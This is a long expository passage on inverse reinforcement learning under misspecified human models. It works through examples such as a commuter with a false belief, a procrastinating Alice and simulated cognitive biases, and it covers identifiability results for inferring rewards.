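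The model predicts that a person's past errors do not predict later ones. Testing this requires records that follow each person over time, and pooling people with different error rates can make independent errors look linked. Suppose half of a group of drivers make an error on 10 per cent of trips and the other half on 40 per cent, all at random. Across the group, the chance of an error is 25 per cent, but after one error the chance that the same driver makes another on a later trip is 34 per cent, only because the first error probably came from a driver with the higher error rate.

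One check is whether people repeat the same error. If two detours are equally long, a careless driver who took the northern one yesterday is equally likely to take either one tomorrow. A driver who keeps taking the northern one has a habit, a false belief or a liking for that road. The check cannot distinguish these causes, but it does show that independent noise is the wrong description.

If the noise model is right, β should be about the same for easy and hard choices. With two options, β is the logarithm of the odds of choosing the better one, divided by the difference in value. Suppose people choose the better option 73 per cent of the time when it is better by 1, which gives β = 1. When it is better by 4, they should choose it 98 per cent of the time. If they choose it only 88 per cent of the time, β is about 0.5 for those choices, and people are making large mistakes far more often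 than β = 1 implies.

Data from experimental games often fail this last check. Haile and colleagues say that most studies estimate a new β for each version of a game, which hides the problem. Of the studies they list that held the noise fixed, one on the traveller's dilemma explained how behaviour changed with the payoffs. Another formally tested and rejected the assumption, and a third found that fixed noise predicted poorly across different games. Some of the researchers suspect that the noise depends on the size of the payoffs. Even for the viewers in Baker and colleagues' mazes, the best model in each experiment used a different β: 2.0 in the first, 0.5 in the second and 5.0 in the third.

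## How a consistent bias is read as a preference

Laidlaw and Dragan describe a commuter who can walk to work by route A, B or C. Route B is the shortest, but the commuter takes route A four days in a row. Suppose A is worth 4 to the commuter, B is worth 5 and C is worth 1, and the commuter takes A every day because they falsely believe the bridge on route B is shut. At β = 1, the softmax gives B a probability of 72 per cent, A 27 per cent and C 1 per cent.

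### Noise cannot reverse a ranking

An observer who knows the three values can try to improve the prediction by lowering β, since the commuter does not seem to follow value closely. Lowering β makes the routes' probabilities more equal, but it never makes A more likely than B. The odds of A over B are exp(β × (4 − 5)), which is below 1 for any positive β and reaches 1 only at β = 0, when all three routes are equally likely.

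The probability of A is 1 / (1 + e^β + e^(−3β)), which is highest when e^(4β) = 3, or β ≈ 0.27. The model then gives B 48 per cent, A 36 per cent and C 16 per cent. So no β gives A, the route the commuter takes every day, a probability above 36 per cent. A negative β would reverse the ranking and make C the most likely route.

Real people also repeat their errors. Laidlaw and Dragan tested the noise model on records of pairs of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup. They knew the reward because the game sets it. In all three kitchens, the model predicted the players' actions no better than random guessing. They show one situation from each kitchen in which a player kept making the same poor move while the model kept predicting a different one. Part of the low score may be due to pauses. Most of the recorded actions were to stand still, so a model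 that gives pauses a low probability will do badly even if it predicts the other actions well.

In IRL the observer can adjust the values to fit the commuter's choices. Raising A's value alone from 4 to 10 increases the probability of A at β = 1 from 27 to 99 per cent. The model now fits the choices very well, and its reward function ranks A first. Nothing in the calculation refers to the bridge, so the observer mistakes the commuter's false belief about it for a preference for route A.

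### Repeated errors as false evidence

Suppose the observer considers only two reward functions, the true one and one that swaps the values of A and B. At β = 1, a day on route A has a probability of 27 per cent under the true values and 72 per cent under the swapped ones. Each such day therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the swapped values by e, or about 2.7. An observer who starts undecided is 98 per cent sure of the wrong answer after four days on route A. One who starts 99 per cent sure of the right answer thinks the wrong one more likely after five.

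A day on route B divides the odds by the same factor, and a day on C does not change them. The evidence therefore depends only on how many more days the commuter takes A than B. A commuter with the same values who chose by the softmax would take B on about 46 more days than A in 100 days, and the observer would become almost certain of the truth. Random errors slow the observer's learning, but the false belief about the bridge causes an error in the same direction every day.

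Multiplying the daily odds is justified only if the commuter makes a new choice each morning. Suppose the commuter picked a route once, by the softmax, and then stuck to it. The first day on A would give odds of 2.7 to 1 in favour of the swapped values, but later days would add nothing, because they follow from the first. After 20 days the correct odds would still be 2.7 to 1, but the noise model would give nearly 500 million to 1. Laidlaw and Dragan's remedy allows for this kind of consistency by applying the noise to the choice of a whole policy.

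With enough data, Bayesian inference settles on the reward function whose predictions come closest to what the person actually does. If p(a) is the share of occasions on which the person takes action a in some state, the distance is

D(R) = Σ p(a) × log(p(a) / P(a | R)),

averaged over the states the person visits. Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence. After n observations, the odds between two reward functions are roughly exp(n × the difference in their distances). If the assumed planner is the one that produced the behaviour, the true reward function has a distance of zero and wins. If it is not, some other reward function may have the smallest distance, and the posterior closes in on that one just as firmly. A narrow posterior is therefore no sign that the planner was right.

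An example from economics shows how far off the best-fitting wrong model can be. *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices* (Heidhues and Strack, 2021) considers someone with five days to complete a task, whose payoff from doing it varies randomly from day to day. Present bias is measured by the weight the person gives to everything after today, with 1 meaning no bias. The simulated person has a weight of 1 and uniformly distributed payoffs. The analyst has unlimited data and knows the mean and spread of the payoffs, but assumes the wrong shape for their distribution. Assuming a normal distribution gives an estimated weight of 0.82, an extreme-value distribution gives 0.56, and a logistic distribution, which a softmax choice between two options implies, gives 0.76.

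In this case, assuming the wrong noise distribution makes a consistent person look biased, the reverse of the commuter's problem. An analyst could hardly detect the error from the fit. Going by the log-likelihoods that Heidhues and Strack report, it would take the records of tens of thousands of people to make the true distribution even three times as probable as the logistic one. In a variant where the person has a real but mild present bias, a longer deadline eventually moves the estimates further from the truth.

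The same reasoning applies to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train chatbots on people's comparisons of answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) considers what happens if stress changes how raters judge. Shifts that are independent and centred on the rater's usual preference act like extra noise, which averages out with more labels. But if working conditions push many judgements the same way, averaging does not remove the shift, and it enters the fitted scores. The paper offers this as a hypothesis and proposes ways to test it, but does not measure such a shift.

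The best-fitting scores can even reverse the raters' average preference. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a case with four answers, a, b, c and d. Raters prefer b to d 98 per cent of the time, d to c 94 per cent and c to b 64 per cent. These preferences form a cycle, so no set of scores can reproduce them. When each answer is weighted by how often the chatbot gives it, the raters' average log-odds favour the pair a and b over the pair c and d. Yet even with unlimited data, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are higher on average for c and d.

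### Changing the reward or raising the noise

An algorithm that assumes random error has two ways to account for a consistent mistake. It can change the reward function until the mistake looks sensible, or lower β until almost any action looks possible. Steinhardt and Evans give an example in which the same algorithm does the first and then the second.

Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she can work, which has a utility of −1, or wait, which has a utility of 0. If she works, she later receives a reward R, minus a tiny amount for each day she has delayed. She waits for eight days and works on the ninth. A perfectly rational Alice would instead work on the first day if R were worth the effort, since delay only reduces the reward, and would never work if it weren't.

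Steinhardt and Evans ran Bayesian inference on Alice's choices, assuming that she was optimal apart from softmax noise of unknown strength. After Alice had waited six days, the inference gave a very high probability that R was less than 1, which would mean that she did not care enough about the paper to write it. When she wrote it on the last possible day, the average estimate of R returned to about its starting value.

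A smaller version of the calculation shows where both answers come from. Suppose R is either 0 or 3, β is either 10 or 0.1, and the observer considers all four combinations equally likely. Each day of delay carries a penalty of 0.1, and the noise enters only when Alice acts. If she is careful (β = 10) and wants the reward, she has a 27 per cent chance of waiting on any one of the early days, so the chance of six waits in a row is 0.04 per cent. If she is careful and doesn't want it, six waits are almost certain. If she is careless (β = 0.1), the chance is about 2 per cent whether or not she wants it. After seeing six waits, the observer is 98.5 per cent sure that Alice doesn't want the reward.

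Then Alice works on day nine. If she were careful and uninterested, the chance of this would be about 1 in 66 million, so the leading explanation is now very unlikely. If she were careful and interested, she would hardly have waited eight days. The probability that she is careless is therefore above 99 per cent. Because a careless person's actions reveal very little about what they want, the probability that Alice cares about the paper rises again to 40 per cent, close to the 50 per cent it started at.

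Alice did want to finish the paper, but she kept putting it off because effort today weighs more with her than the same effort tomorrow. Steinhardt and Evans's second model allows for this bias, known as hyperbolic discounting, as well as for noise. The first model led the observer to conclude confidently, and wrongly, that Alice doesn't care. With the second, the observer never becomes confident of that, but can conclude almost nothing about what she wants. They add that a longer deadline would widen the gap between the two models.

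Their example shows that the failure can happen, but not how often, because they chose Alice's behaviour to suit the second model. Real procrastination probably has several causes. Chebolu and Dayan simulated the patterns of task completion that result from different mechanisms, including ordinary discounting of the future, inconsistent discounting, and waiting for something more interesting to turn up. An observer who replaces the noise model with hyperbolic discounting still has to find out which of these mechanisms explains Alice's behaviour.

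The algorithm can also change the reward and raise the noise in the same fit. Evans and colleagues simulate a person who eats at a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for doughnuts and attributes the café visit to noise, which makes its predictions of later choices vague. When the model allows for temptation, it gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café. This favours the café only slightly, but it is based on just three meals, and the probability rises if the prior treats high noise as unlikely.

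Regular mistakes tend to change the inferred reward, because some reward function usually makes them look sensible. Behaviour that no reward function can explain raises the estimated noise instead. This may be safer, since it leaves the observer unsure rather than wrong, but if a single β covers everything Alice does, her one late paper also makes the observer learn less from all her other choices.

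### False beliefs and missed deadlines

Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who travels to a café that has already closed. An algorithm that assumes people know all the relevant facts can't attribute the trip to a wish for coffee, because the person would have known the café was closed. It infers instead that the person likes walks, since that would explain the trip.

Someone who finds a café closed will probably check the opening hours next time, but people keep making other mistakes. Steinhardt and Evans also imagine a person who keeps forgetting their passwords and resetting them. An algorithm that does not account for forgetting might infer that the person intends to keep resetting passwords, and every further reset would support that inference.

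Observers can also be wrong about what a person is able to do. If someone takes the stairs because the lift is broken, an observer who thinks the lift works may conclude that the person likes stairs. Steinhardt and Evans raise a harder case in which someone attacks an airline pilot, who hits back by reflex. Whether this reveals anything about the pilot's values depends on what went on in the pilot's mind, which no video shows. Software that labels every movement in the video as a deliberate action would treat the blow as evidence of the pilot's values without anyone having considered whether it is.

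The planning fallacy leads to a similar error. Suppose one of Buehler, Griffin and Ross's thesis students wants to finish by 1 June, starts 34 days before then, and finishes on 23 June. An observer who assumes the student knows how long a thesis takes would expect anyone aiming for 1 June to start three weeks sooner, so the start date fits a goal of 23 June much better. Observing several projects would correct this error if the student's estimates were too high as often as too low, but a student who underestimates how long every project takes will seem to want to finish every project late.

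An observer who knows that the student is biased must also identify the right bias. Shah and colleagues consider an observer who explains a student's late nights by hyperbolic discounting when the real cause is the planning fallacy. The observer might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night, when the student did it only to get the paper submitted. A machine that acted on this conclusion could delete the unfinished paper so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

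### A wrong reward that predicts well

In Steinhardt and Evans's example, a person spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model that treats the task as enjoyable and gives it a 99 per cent probability every day is badly wrong only on the last day. Its total log-probability for the 100 days is 99 × log 0.99 + log 0.01, or about −5.6. To match that, a model with the right goal must give the person's actions an average probability of nearly 95 per cent a day. If small errors about how the work leads to the goal lower that average to 94 per cent, the wrong reward function scores higher, even though only the model with the right goal predicted what the person did on day 100.

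The two models make different predictions when the situation changes. If a shortcut to the goal appears, the model in which the person enjoys the task predicts that they will ignore it and carry on. Steinhardt and Evans suggest giving extra weight to the predictions most closely tied to the reward.

That requires data in which those moments appear. Internet companies have short records of very many people, but it is hard to infer one person's long-term plan from short records of different people. They also have long records of some individuals, but these cover only what those people do online. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a student who reads course notes on most days. The log includes the reading, but probably not the exam and the internship it leads to. Day 100 is missing from such a record, and a model in which the student simply enjoys course notes may never make an obvious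 error.

### Whether finer predictions would expose the error

Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that more detailed predictions would separate the two models even without day 100. Someone preparing for an exam reads the chapters on the syllabus and skips the rest, while someone reading for pleasure has no reason to. They call the objection reasonable, but point to a case where a similar expectation failed. Linguistic theory gave reason to expect that models with grammatical trees would predict the next word of a sentence better than models that treat language as a plain sequence, but in 2017, when they wrote, the sequence models predicted better. Language models have improved greatly since then, still without built-in trees, so their example still holds. It is only an analogy, though, and reading habits may be more revealing than word order.

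Detailed data can expose an error only if the algorithm can represent a better explanation. A person who reaches the closed café, tries the door and turns straight round was clearly not out for a walk. But an algorithm that can't represent false beliefs must explain the extra detail with more noise or another reward, such as a liking for trying doors.

Two explanations may also predict nearly the same behaviour. Heidhues and Strack compare two simulated people who each have 30 days to pay a parking fine, and for whom the trouble of paying varies from day to day. One has no present bias. The other counts everything after today at 80 per cent of its value, and the trouble of paying follows a slightly different distribution. On each day, the chance that someone who has not yet paid will pay differs by less than 0.5 per cent between the two. On the last day it is just over 73 per cent for both,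 so a rush at the deadline is not a reliable sign of procrastination.

Heidhues and Strack also prove a general result for people who are either fully aware or entirely unaware of their present bias. Suppose that the chance of completing a task, among those who have not yet done so, never falls as the deadline approaches. If the observer knows nothing about how the costs are distributed, a record of when people finish is compatible with any degree of present bias. Asking people how much they would pay to continue helps more than recording their completion times in finer detail. In the five-day example, daily answers to this question reveal almost nothing about the bias. With 20 days of answers, the observer can estimate it closely, provided they already know how the person discounts the distant future.

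Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, reach a similar conclusion about people who misread the results of their choices. In their model, a user repeatedly picks among options that either succeed or fail, and learns from the results. Suppose the user mistakes a fifth of failures for successes. An option that succeeds half the time will seem to succeed 60 per cent of the time, and the user will behave exactly like an unbiased user whose option really succeeds that often. However long the observer watches, it cannot distinguish these two users by their actions alone. The proof assumes the observer sees neither the results nor the true success rates, so it does not apply to a driver on a road network the observer knows well.

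The observer can sometimes learn more by intervening. Biechy and colleagues also study confirmation bias, in which a user discounts bad news about an option they already trust. They prove that the observer can detect this bias by making the trusted option fail many times in a row, because a biased user keeps choosing it when an unbiased user would give up. They leave open whether watching alone could reveal confirmation bias. The test cannot detect some simpler biases, such as overlooking a fixed share of successes but never mistaking a failure for a success.

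Steinhardt and Evans think that even perfect prediction in every situation would not always be enough to show what a person values. They describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a completely effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the health risks or is convinced that he would relapse. The theory that Bob values smoking correctly predicts his behaviour in that situation and many others. But most people would not want a machine to offer Bob cigarettes at random moments if it was meant to help him.

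People who conclude that Bob doesn't value smoking rely on their experience of addiction, which is hard to express as an assumption about how Bob chooses. Several researchers have proposed giving more weight to choices people make after long thought, expert advice or a trial period, reasoning that these choices are closer to what people value. Steinhardt and Evans think it is hard to turn this idea into a practical algorithm that learns safely.

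## How large the error is in simulations with known biases

To measure the error in an inferred reward function, an experimenter needs to know the true one, which nobody knows for a real person. Asking people what they want doesn't solve this, because the experimenter still has to assume something about which biases affect the answers. Chan and colleagues point out that a wrong assumption here would leave the experimenter permanently mistaken. An experimenter also can't choose a volunteer's biases. Chan and colleagues therefore simulate people. They pick a reward function and a bias, compute how someone with both would act, and run IRL on the actions to see how much probability it assigns to the original reward function.

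### Biases as changes to the Bellman equation

A rational simulated person values each state by the Bellman equation,

V(s) = max Σ P(s′ | s, a) × (r + γ × V(s′)),

where the maximum runs over the actions, r is the reward for the step and γ is 0.99. Each bias changes one part of the equation. Boltzmann noise replaces the maximum with the softmax-weighted average described earlier.

Two biases change the probabilities. The *illusion of control* raises each one to a power n and rescales them to add up to 1:

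P′(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, a)ⁿ / Σ P(s″ | s, a)ⁿ.

Suppose someone crossing a frozen lake moves as intended 80 per cent of the time and slips to each side 10 per cent of the time. At n = 2, they believe they will move as intended 97 per cent of the time. At n = 0.1, they believe they will do so only 38 per cent of the time, so values below 1 describe people who underestimate their control.

*Optimism* makes good outcomes seem more likely:

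P′(s′ | s, a) ∝ P(s′ | s, a) × exp(ω × (r + γ × V(s′))).

If a fair coin pays 1 for heads and nothing for tails, a person with ω = 1 thinks heads has a 73 per cent chance. A person with a negative ω is pessimistic.

Loss aversion changes the reward. A gain of r counts as log(1 + r), and a loss of the same size counts as −c × log(1 + r). With c = 2, a gain of 10 counts as 2.4 and a loss of 10 as −4.8. The logarithm also makes people less sensitive to scale, so a gain of 100 counts for less than twice as much as a gain of 10.

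Another bias changes how people combine rewards over time. They sometimes judge an experience by its most intense moment and ignore how long it lasted. A simulated person with the extreme form of this bias maximises the largest single reward along the way, and so prefers one day worth 10 to a fortnight of days worth 9.

The last three biases are forms of short-sightedness. The first is a lower γ. The second is counting rewards within h steps at full value and ignoring all later ones. The third is the hyperbolic discounting that made Alice put off her paper.

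### The test environments

Chan and colleagues first generated 20 random environments with ten states and two actions each. Every action leads to one of two states, with random probabilities. Three states carry rewards, each with four possible values, giving 4³ = 64 candidate reward functions. The observer sees 3, 15 or 30 actions and applies Bayes' theorem exactly. This rules out the approximation errors that outweighed the gains when Shah and colleagues tried to learn planners from data.

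The score is the *log loss*, which is −log of the probability the observer finally assigns to the true reward function. An observer who is certain of the true reward function scores 0, and one who ignores the behaviour and treats all 64 candidates as equally likely scores log 64, or about 4.16. The score has no upper limit, so an observer who assigns the true reward function a probability of one in a million scores 13.8.

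They then repeated the test with 25 candidate reward functions on a five-by-five frozen lake with holes to avoid, and with four candidates in a driving simulator.

### Assuming noise can be worse than not inferring

An observer that assumed Boltzmann noise with β = 10 did far worse on people with other biases than an observer that knew the bias. In some cases it would have done better to ignore the behaviour altogether. The error added by using the wrong model was much larger than the differences in error between correctly modelled biases. Chan and colleagues found the same in the driving simulator.

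In one example from the lake, a short-sighted person who looks at most four steps ahead walks to the reward at the bottom of the grid because the one at the top is farther away than that. An observer who assumes the person's mistakes are random concludes that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one, although the person would have gone to the bottom however large the top reward was.

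The loss can be larger than that of a guess, as it is for the commuter who wrongly believes that the bridge is shut. With two candidate reward functions, guessing gives a loss of log 2, or 0.69. After four days on route A, an observer who assumes β = 1 gives the truth a probability of 1.8 per cent, which is a loss of 4.0. Each further day adds about 1 to the loss.

At β = 10, each further day would add about 10 to the loss. At β = 0.1, the loss after 30 days would be about 3, which is still worse than guessing. The fixed β in Chan and colleagues' comparison may therefore account for part of the error. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* reports, from simulations and a user study, that overestimating people's rationality can make the inferred reward much less accurate. Fitting β to the data might have reduced the loss. Still, the comparison reflects common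 practice, since *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes a fixed β as the standard approach.

Log loss also penalises confident errors heavily. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, use a milder measure, the squared distance between the inferred reward and the true one. In their gridworlds, a person can stop at a nearby square worth 1 or go on past lava to a goal whose value the observer has to infer. Moves go astray 30 per cent of the time. Hong and colleagues simulated people who underestimate that risk and people who are short-sighted, increasing each bias gradually from zero. The reward error also grew gradually, and small differences between the assumed and actual behaviour never produced a large error.

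Hong and colleagues also collected data from ten real people playing Lunar Lander, a game where the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer where the pad was, which had a right answer as long as the players were trying to land on it. Many players didn't allow properly for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to copy the players, then gave the observer a series of models ranging from near-perfect play to this copied policy. The closer the model was to the copied policy, the smaller the error in the pad's inferred position.

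This is encouraging for anyone trying to improve a planner step by step. But a researcher who has to guess at the bias may take steps in the wrong direction, which mixing in the players' own behaviour rules out.

### Knowing the bias but not its strength

Chan and colleagues next gave the observer the right type of bias with the wrong strength. In many cases, assuming this bias still gave a much lower loss than assuming noise. The observer didn't always need the exact type either. When the simulated person planned a fixed number of steps ahead and the observer assumed a low γ instead, or the other way round, the inference was still significantly better than with Boltzmann noise.

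In these tests each person had exactly one bias, and the observer knew at least its general kind. With real people, even identifying the kind is difficult. Psychologists often fit models that allow different learning rates for good and bad news, and conclude that people learn too much from good news and from evidence that confirms their choices. *Bias or Optimality?* (2025) reports that fitting such a model to a simulated agent that learned by Bayes' theorem, and had neither bias, produced estimates showing both. An observer who took a bias from this literature might therefore correct for one the person doesn't have.

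Changing the planner had a much smaller effect in a study of real people. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used records of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking on a simulated highway. They compared a standard planner, which looks ahead without limit, with one whose foresight is limited and varies with the situation. Limited foresight raised the share of actions predicted correctly from 55 to 65 per cent for crossing and from 63 to 72 per cent for overtaking.

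The two planners nonetheless led to similar rewards, with correlations of about 0.75 on the road and 0.86 on the highway. Running the same method twice gave correlations of 0.80 to 0.85 and 0.83 to 0.88, so changing the planner altered the reward only a little more than rerunning the training. The rewards may be similar because the limited planner in Kim and colleagues' study still has a learned estimate of what lies beyond its horizon, whereas Chan and colleagues' short-sighted person counts it as zero. The correlations also compare one inferred reward with another, so both could be wrong in the same way.

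### When a biased person reveals more

Chan and colleagues found that when the observer knew the exact bias, every type of bias except loss aversion had at least one strength at which 30 actions revealed more than 30 actions by a rational person. They had expected rational people to be the easiest to learn from. Optimism with ω = 3.16 was the most informative, followed by the illusion of control with n = 0.1 and Boltzmann noise with β = 10. Optimism of that strength is a large error, since someone with ω = 3.16 gives a fair coin a 96 per cent chance of landing on the side that pays 1.

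The differences were highly statistically significant, but with roughly 800,000 simulated observations, even a tiny difference would be. Chan and colleagues tested only the best-performing strength of each bias. Many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made the inference worse.

Behaviour is informative when it changes with what the person wants. On the lake, a distant reward is worth 4 and a nearer one is worth either 0 or 1. A rational person takes the same detour around the hole to the distant reward in both cases. A person who plans only five steps ahead goes to the nearer reward if it is worth 1, so their route shows which value it has.

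Chan and colleagues measure this by *mutual information*,

I = H(reward) − H(reward | policy),

the observer's uncertainty before seeing the policy minus the uncertainty left afterwards. Their proof uses a single choice between an option worth θ, a positive whole number, and one worth 0. A rational person always takes the first option, so the policy carries no information about θ. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 takes it 73 per cent of the time if θ is 1, 88 per cent if it is 2 and 95 per cent if it is 3. Every θ gives a different percentage, so the policy identifies θ completely.

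Real data may not come near this limit. If θ is 10, the person takes the worse option about once in 22,000 choices, and if it is 11, about once in 60,000, so an observer would need to see an enormous number of choices to tell the two apart. The observer must also know β, since doubling it has the same effect as doubling θ.

The value of θ matters only when the situation changes. Suppose the person can now take a gamble that pays θ with probability 0.4 and otherwise loses 1. The gamble is worth taking if θ is 2 but not if θ is 1, and an observer who has watched only rational choices can't tell whether θ is 1 or 2.

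Other researchers have asked the same question about people who are still learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves that someone whose average loss from poor choices shrinks to zero may reveal only which action is best. If the person's choices instead converge to a Boltzmann distribution, their frequencies reveal the reward values, provided β is known and the sum of the rewards is fixed. *Accounting for Human Learning When Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) finds small examples in which a learner reveals more than a noisily rational person does, but also finds that using the wrong model can again lead to poor inference.

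In the driving simulator, a car has to merge into a lane with two slower cars. The four candidate reward functions differ in how much the driver cares about keeping up speed. The driver plans 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead, takes the first step and plans again. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between the two cars under all four reward functions. A driver who plans three or five steps ahead goes off the road to overtake the car in front if they care enough about speed.

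Guessing among four candidates gives a loss of log 4, or 1.386. The observer's loss was 1.383 for a driver who planned seven steps ahead, 0.824 for five and 0.690 for three. The three-step loss fits a case where two of the four reward functions lead to overtaking and two to merging, so the behaviour narrows four candidates to two, for a loss of log 2 = 0.693. The five-step loss fits a case where only one leads to overtaking, which gives an average loss of 0.75 × log 3 = 0.824.

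Chan and colleagues also tried a method that returns a single best estimate of the reward weights. They scored it by cosine similarity, where 1 means the relative weights are exactly right. It scored 0.999 with three steps, 0.940 with five and 0.350 with seven. They started the algorithm at the true weights, so with seven steps it moved far from the right answer. Yet a car acting on the seven-step estimate achieved 86 per cent of the possible improvement over driving straight on at constant speed.

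The observer knew the driver's planning horizon exactly. Chan and colleagues accept that benefiting from a bias requires a precise model of it, but a rough one is often enough to do better than assuming noise. They suggest training people to act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task to a robot, but they haven't tested this on anyone.

### Misjudging the person's options

The softmax compares the chosen action with the person's other options, so a wrong list of options also distorts the result. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) describe a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper, larger pack. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two packs will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

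Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in four gridworlds containing lava. A simulated person picks the best route from a random list, and the observer infers how much the person minds lava and extra steps, using either the right list or a wrong one. *Regret* is the reward lost by acting on what was inferred from the wrong list rather than the right one, so negative regret means the wrong list helped. They did 24 runs of each kind.

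| Was the best route on the person's list? | The observer's mistake | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves out some of the person's routes | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds routes the person didn't have | −0.04 |
| Yes | Both | −0.001 |
| No | Adds routes the person didn't have | 0.228 |
| No | Both | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so a typical mistake did no harm. The large mean in the last row comes from a few very bad runs, and one with a regret of 24.7 accounts for half of it. In one example of this kind, the person had two bad routes and took the one with slightly less lava. The other routes on the observer's list were all shorter and had less lava, so the observer concluded that the person liked both lava and long routes.

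Freedman and colleagues prove why the first two rows mirror each other. If the person would pick the same route from either list, swapping the lists turns any loss into an equal gain, so regret averages zero when both versions of the mistake are equally common. This cancellation isn't guaranteed when the observer always errs in the same direction.

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming that the person chose from a long list of options, because adding routes did little harm on average, while leaving some out could lead to the worst case. That advice wouldn't have helped with the peanuts, where the robot's list was already too long. They also simulated a person who took the word "goal" to mean the end of the walk and never considered routes that stopped elsewhere. The observer assumed that the person had rejected a lava-free route, and the regret was 0.67.

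Economists have measured the effect of a wrong list of options on real choices. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021), in *What do Consumers Consider Before they Choose*, gave 149 Yale students $25 each and asked them to make 50 choices among goods from the university bookstore, one of which was carried out. Each screen showed a random selection from ten goods at random prices, and expensive goods were more likely to appear.

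With the true lists, a softmax model estimated that a $10 price increase cuts the odds of choosing a good by 82 per cent. A model that assumed the students always saw all ten goods estimated a 42 per cent cut. Expensive goods had sold well partly because they appeared more often, so the second model underestimated how much students disliked high prices. It also reversed the sign of four of the nine scores for how much students liked each good relative to the tenth, although two of those four were close to zero with the true lists.

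People who rate a machine's behaviour may also consider possibilities that the observer doesn't know about. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which participants' beliefs about what an agent can do significantly changed their stated preferences.

An observer could try to infer the list along with the reward, but a model that allows any list may fit any set of choices. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) tested a model of limited attention that perfectly explained every human subject in one dataset, but also every simulated subject who chose at random.

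Abaluck and Adams-Prassl restrict the list with prices. Under their assumptions, if people consider everything, raising the price of tea changes coffee sales by as much as raising the price of coffee changes tea sales. A difference between the two means that prices affect what people notice. In the bookstore experiment, this method recovered a price effect close to the right one without using the true lists. *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* (2026) points out that the same difference can arise among people who consider everything, if a price rise leaves them with noticeably less to spend. That should hardly matter for a $20 bookstore purchase, but it could for a car or a house.

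## What has been proved about wrong human models

Simulations measure how much error a wrong planner causes for particular biases in particular environments, while a proof can cover every reward function. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) combines and extends the results of several earlier papers on wrong human models.

Call the true planner g and the assumed planner f. A person with the reward function R* follows the policy g(R*). An algorithm with unlimited data sees this policy exactly and returns some reward function R′ that would produce the same policy under its own planner, so that

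f(R′) = g(R*).

The planner f is *robust* to g if every such R′ is close enough to R*, whatever R* is. The data are unlimited, so sampling cannot cause the error. The definition also requires f to give a good answer when it is the true planner, and to be able to produce every policy that g can. Without this last condition, the algorithm might be given behaviour that f cannot produce, and its output would then depend on its implementation.

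### When two reward functions count as the same

Skalse and Abate use two standards in their 2023 paper for how close R′ must be to R*. The weaker one requires them to have the same best policies, which is enough for a machine that can find a best policy and carry it out. The stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order, which matters when a machine has to choose among imperfect policies.

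The stricter standard includes policies that choose at random, so it also constrains the gaps between values. Suppose three restaurants are worth 3, 2 and 0 to a diner, and an algorithm infers 3, 1 and 0. The inferred order is right, but a coin toss between the first and last restaurants is worth 1.5. That is less than the second restaurant's true value of 2 but more than its inferred value of 1, so the algorithm wrongly ranks the coin toss above the second restaurant.

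Reward functions that look very different can rank all policies identically. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking, and neither does moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action, as long as the average stays the same. The commuter at the bus stop gets 9 for a step in which the bus comes (10 for the office, minus 1 for the wait) and −1 for a step in which it doesn't. With a one-half chance of a bus, the average is 4. A reward function that gives 0 when the bus comes and 8 when it doesn't has the same average, so it ranks every policy the same way.

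The third change is *potential shaping*, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999. It assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state and adjusts each reward accordingly:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose a reward function gives the commuter an extra 9 for walking into a café and takes away 10 at the next step, when they leave. At a discount rate of 0.9, losing 10 one step later counts as losing 9 now, so the café is no more attractive than before. Over a whole journey, these adjustments cancel except for −Φ(start), which is the same for every policy. Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies identically only if some combination of scaling, moving reward between outcomes and potential shaping turns one into the other.

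### Which wrong planners do no harm

An algorithm that assumes Boltzmann rationality treats more frequent actions as more valuable, so it correctly identifies the optimal policies if the person's most likely action in every state is optimal. Skalse and Abate prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient when the person takes every action with nonzero probability. They expect the result to hold without that assumption for most sensible algorithms, which would treat an action that never occurs as very unlikely rather than impossible.

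The condition allows for many kinds of noise besides the softmax. For example, someone at a ticket machine might press the right button 80 per cent of the time and each of two wrong buttons 10 per cent of the time. The algorithm correctly infers which ticket they want most, but it also infers that the other two are equally good, even if one would do almost as well and the other is useless.

This person's choices, like nearly all others, therefore fail the stricter standard. Skalse and Abate prove that an algorithm assuming Boltzmann rationality recovers the full ranking of policies only if its planner is right in every respect except the value of β. A wrong β only rescales the inferred rewards. But the person's true β must be the same in every state, so the result doesn't cover someone who is more careful at some junctions than at others.

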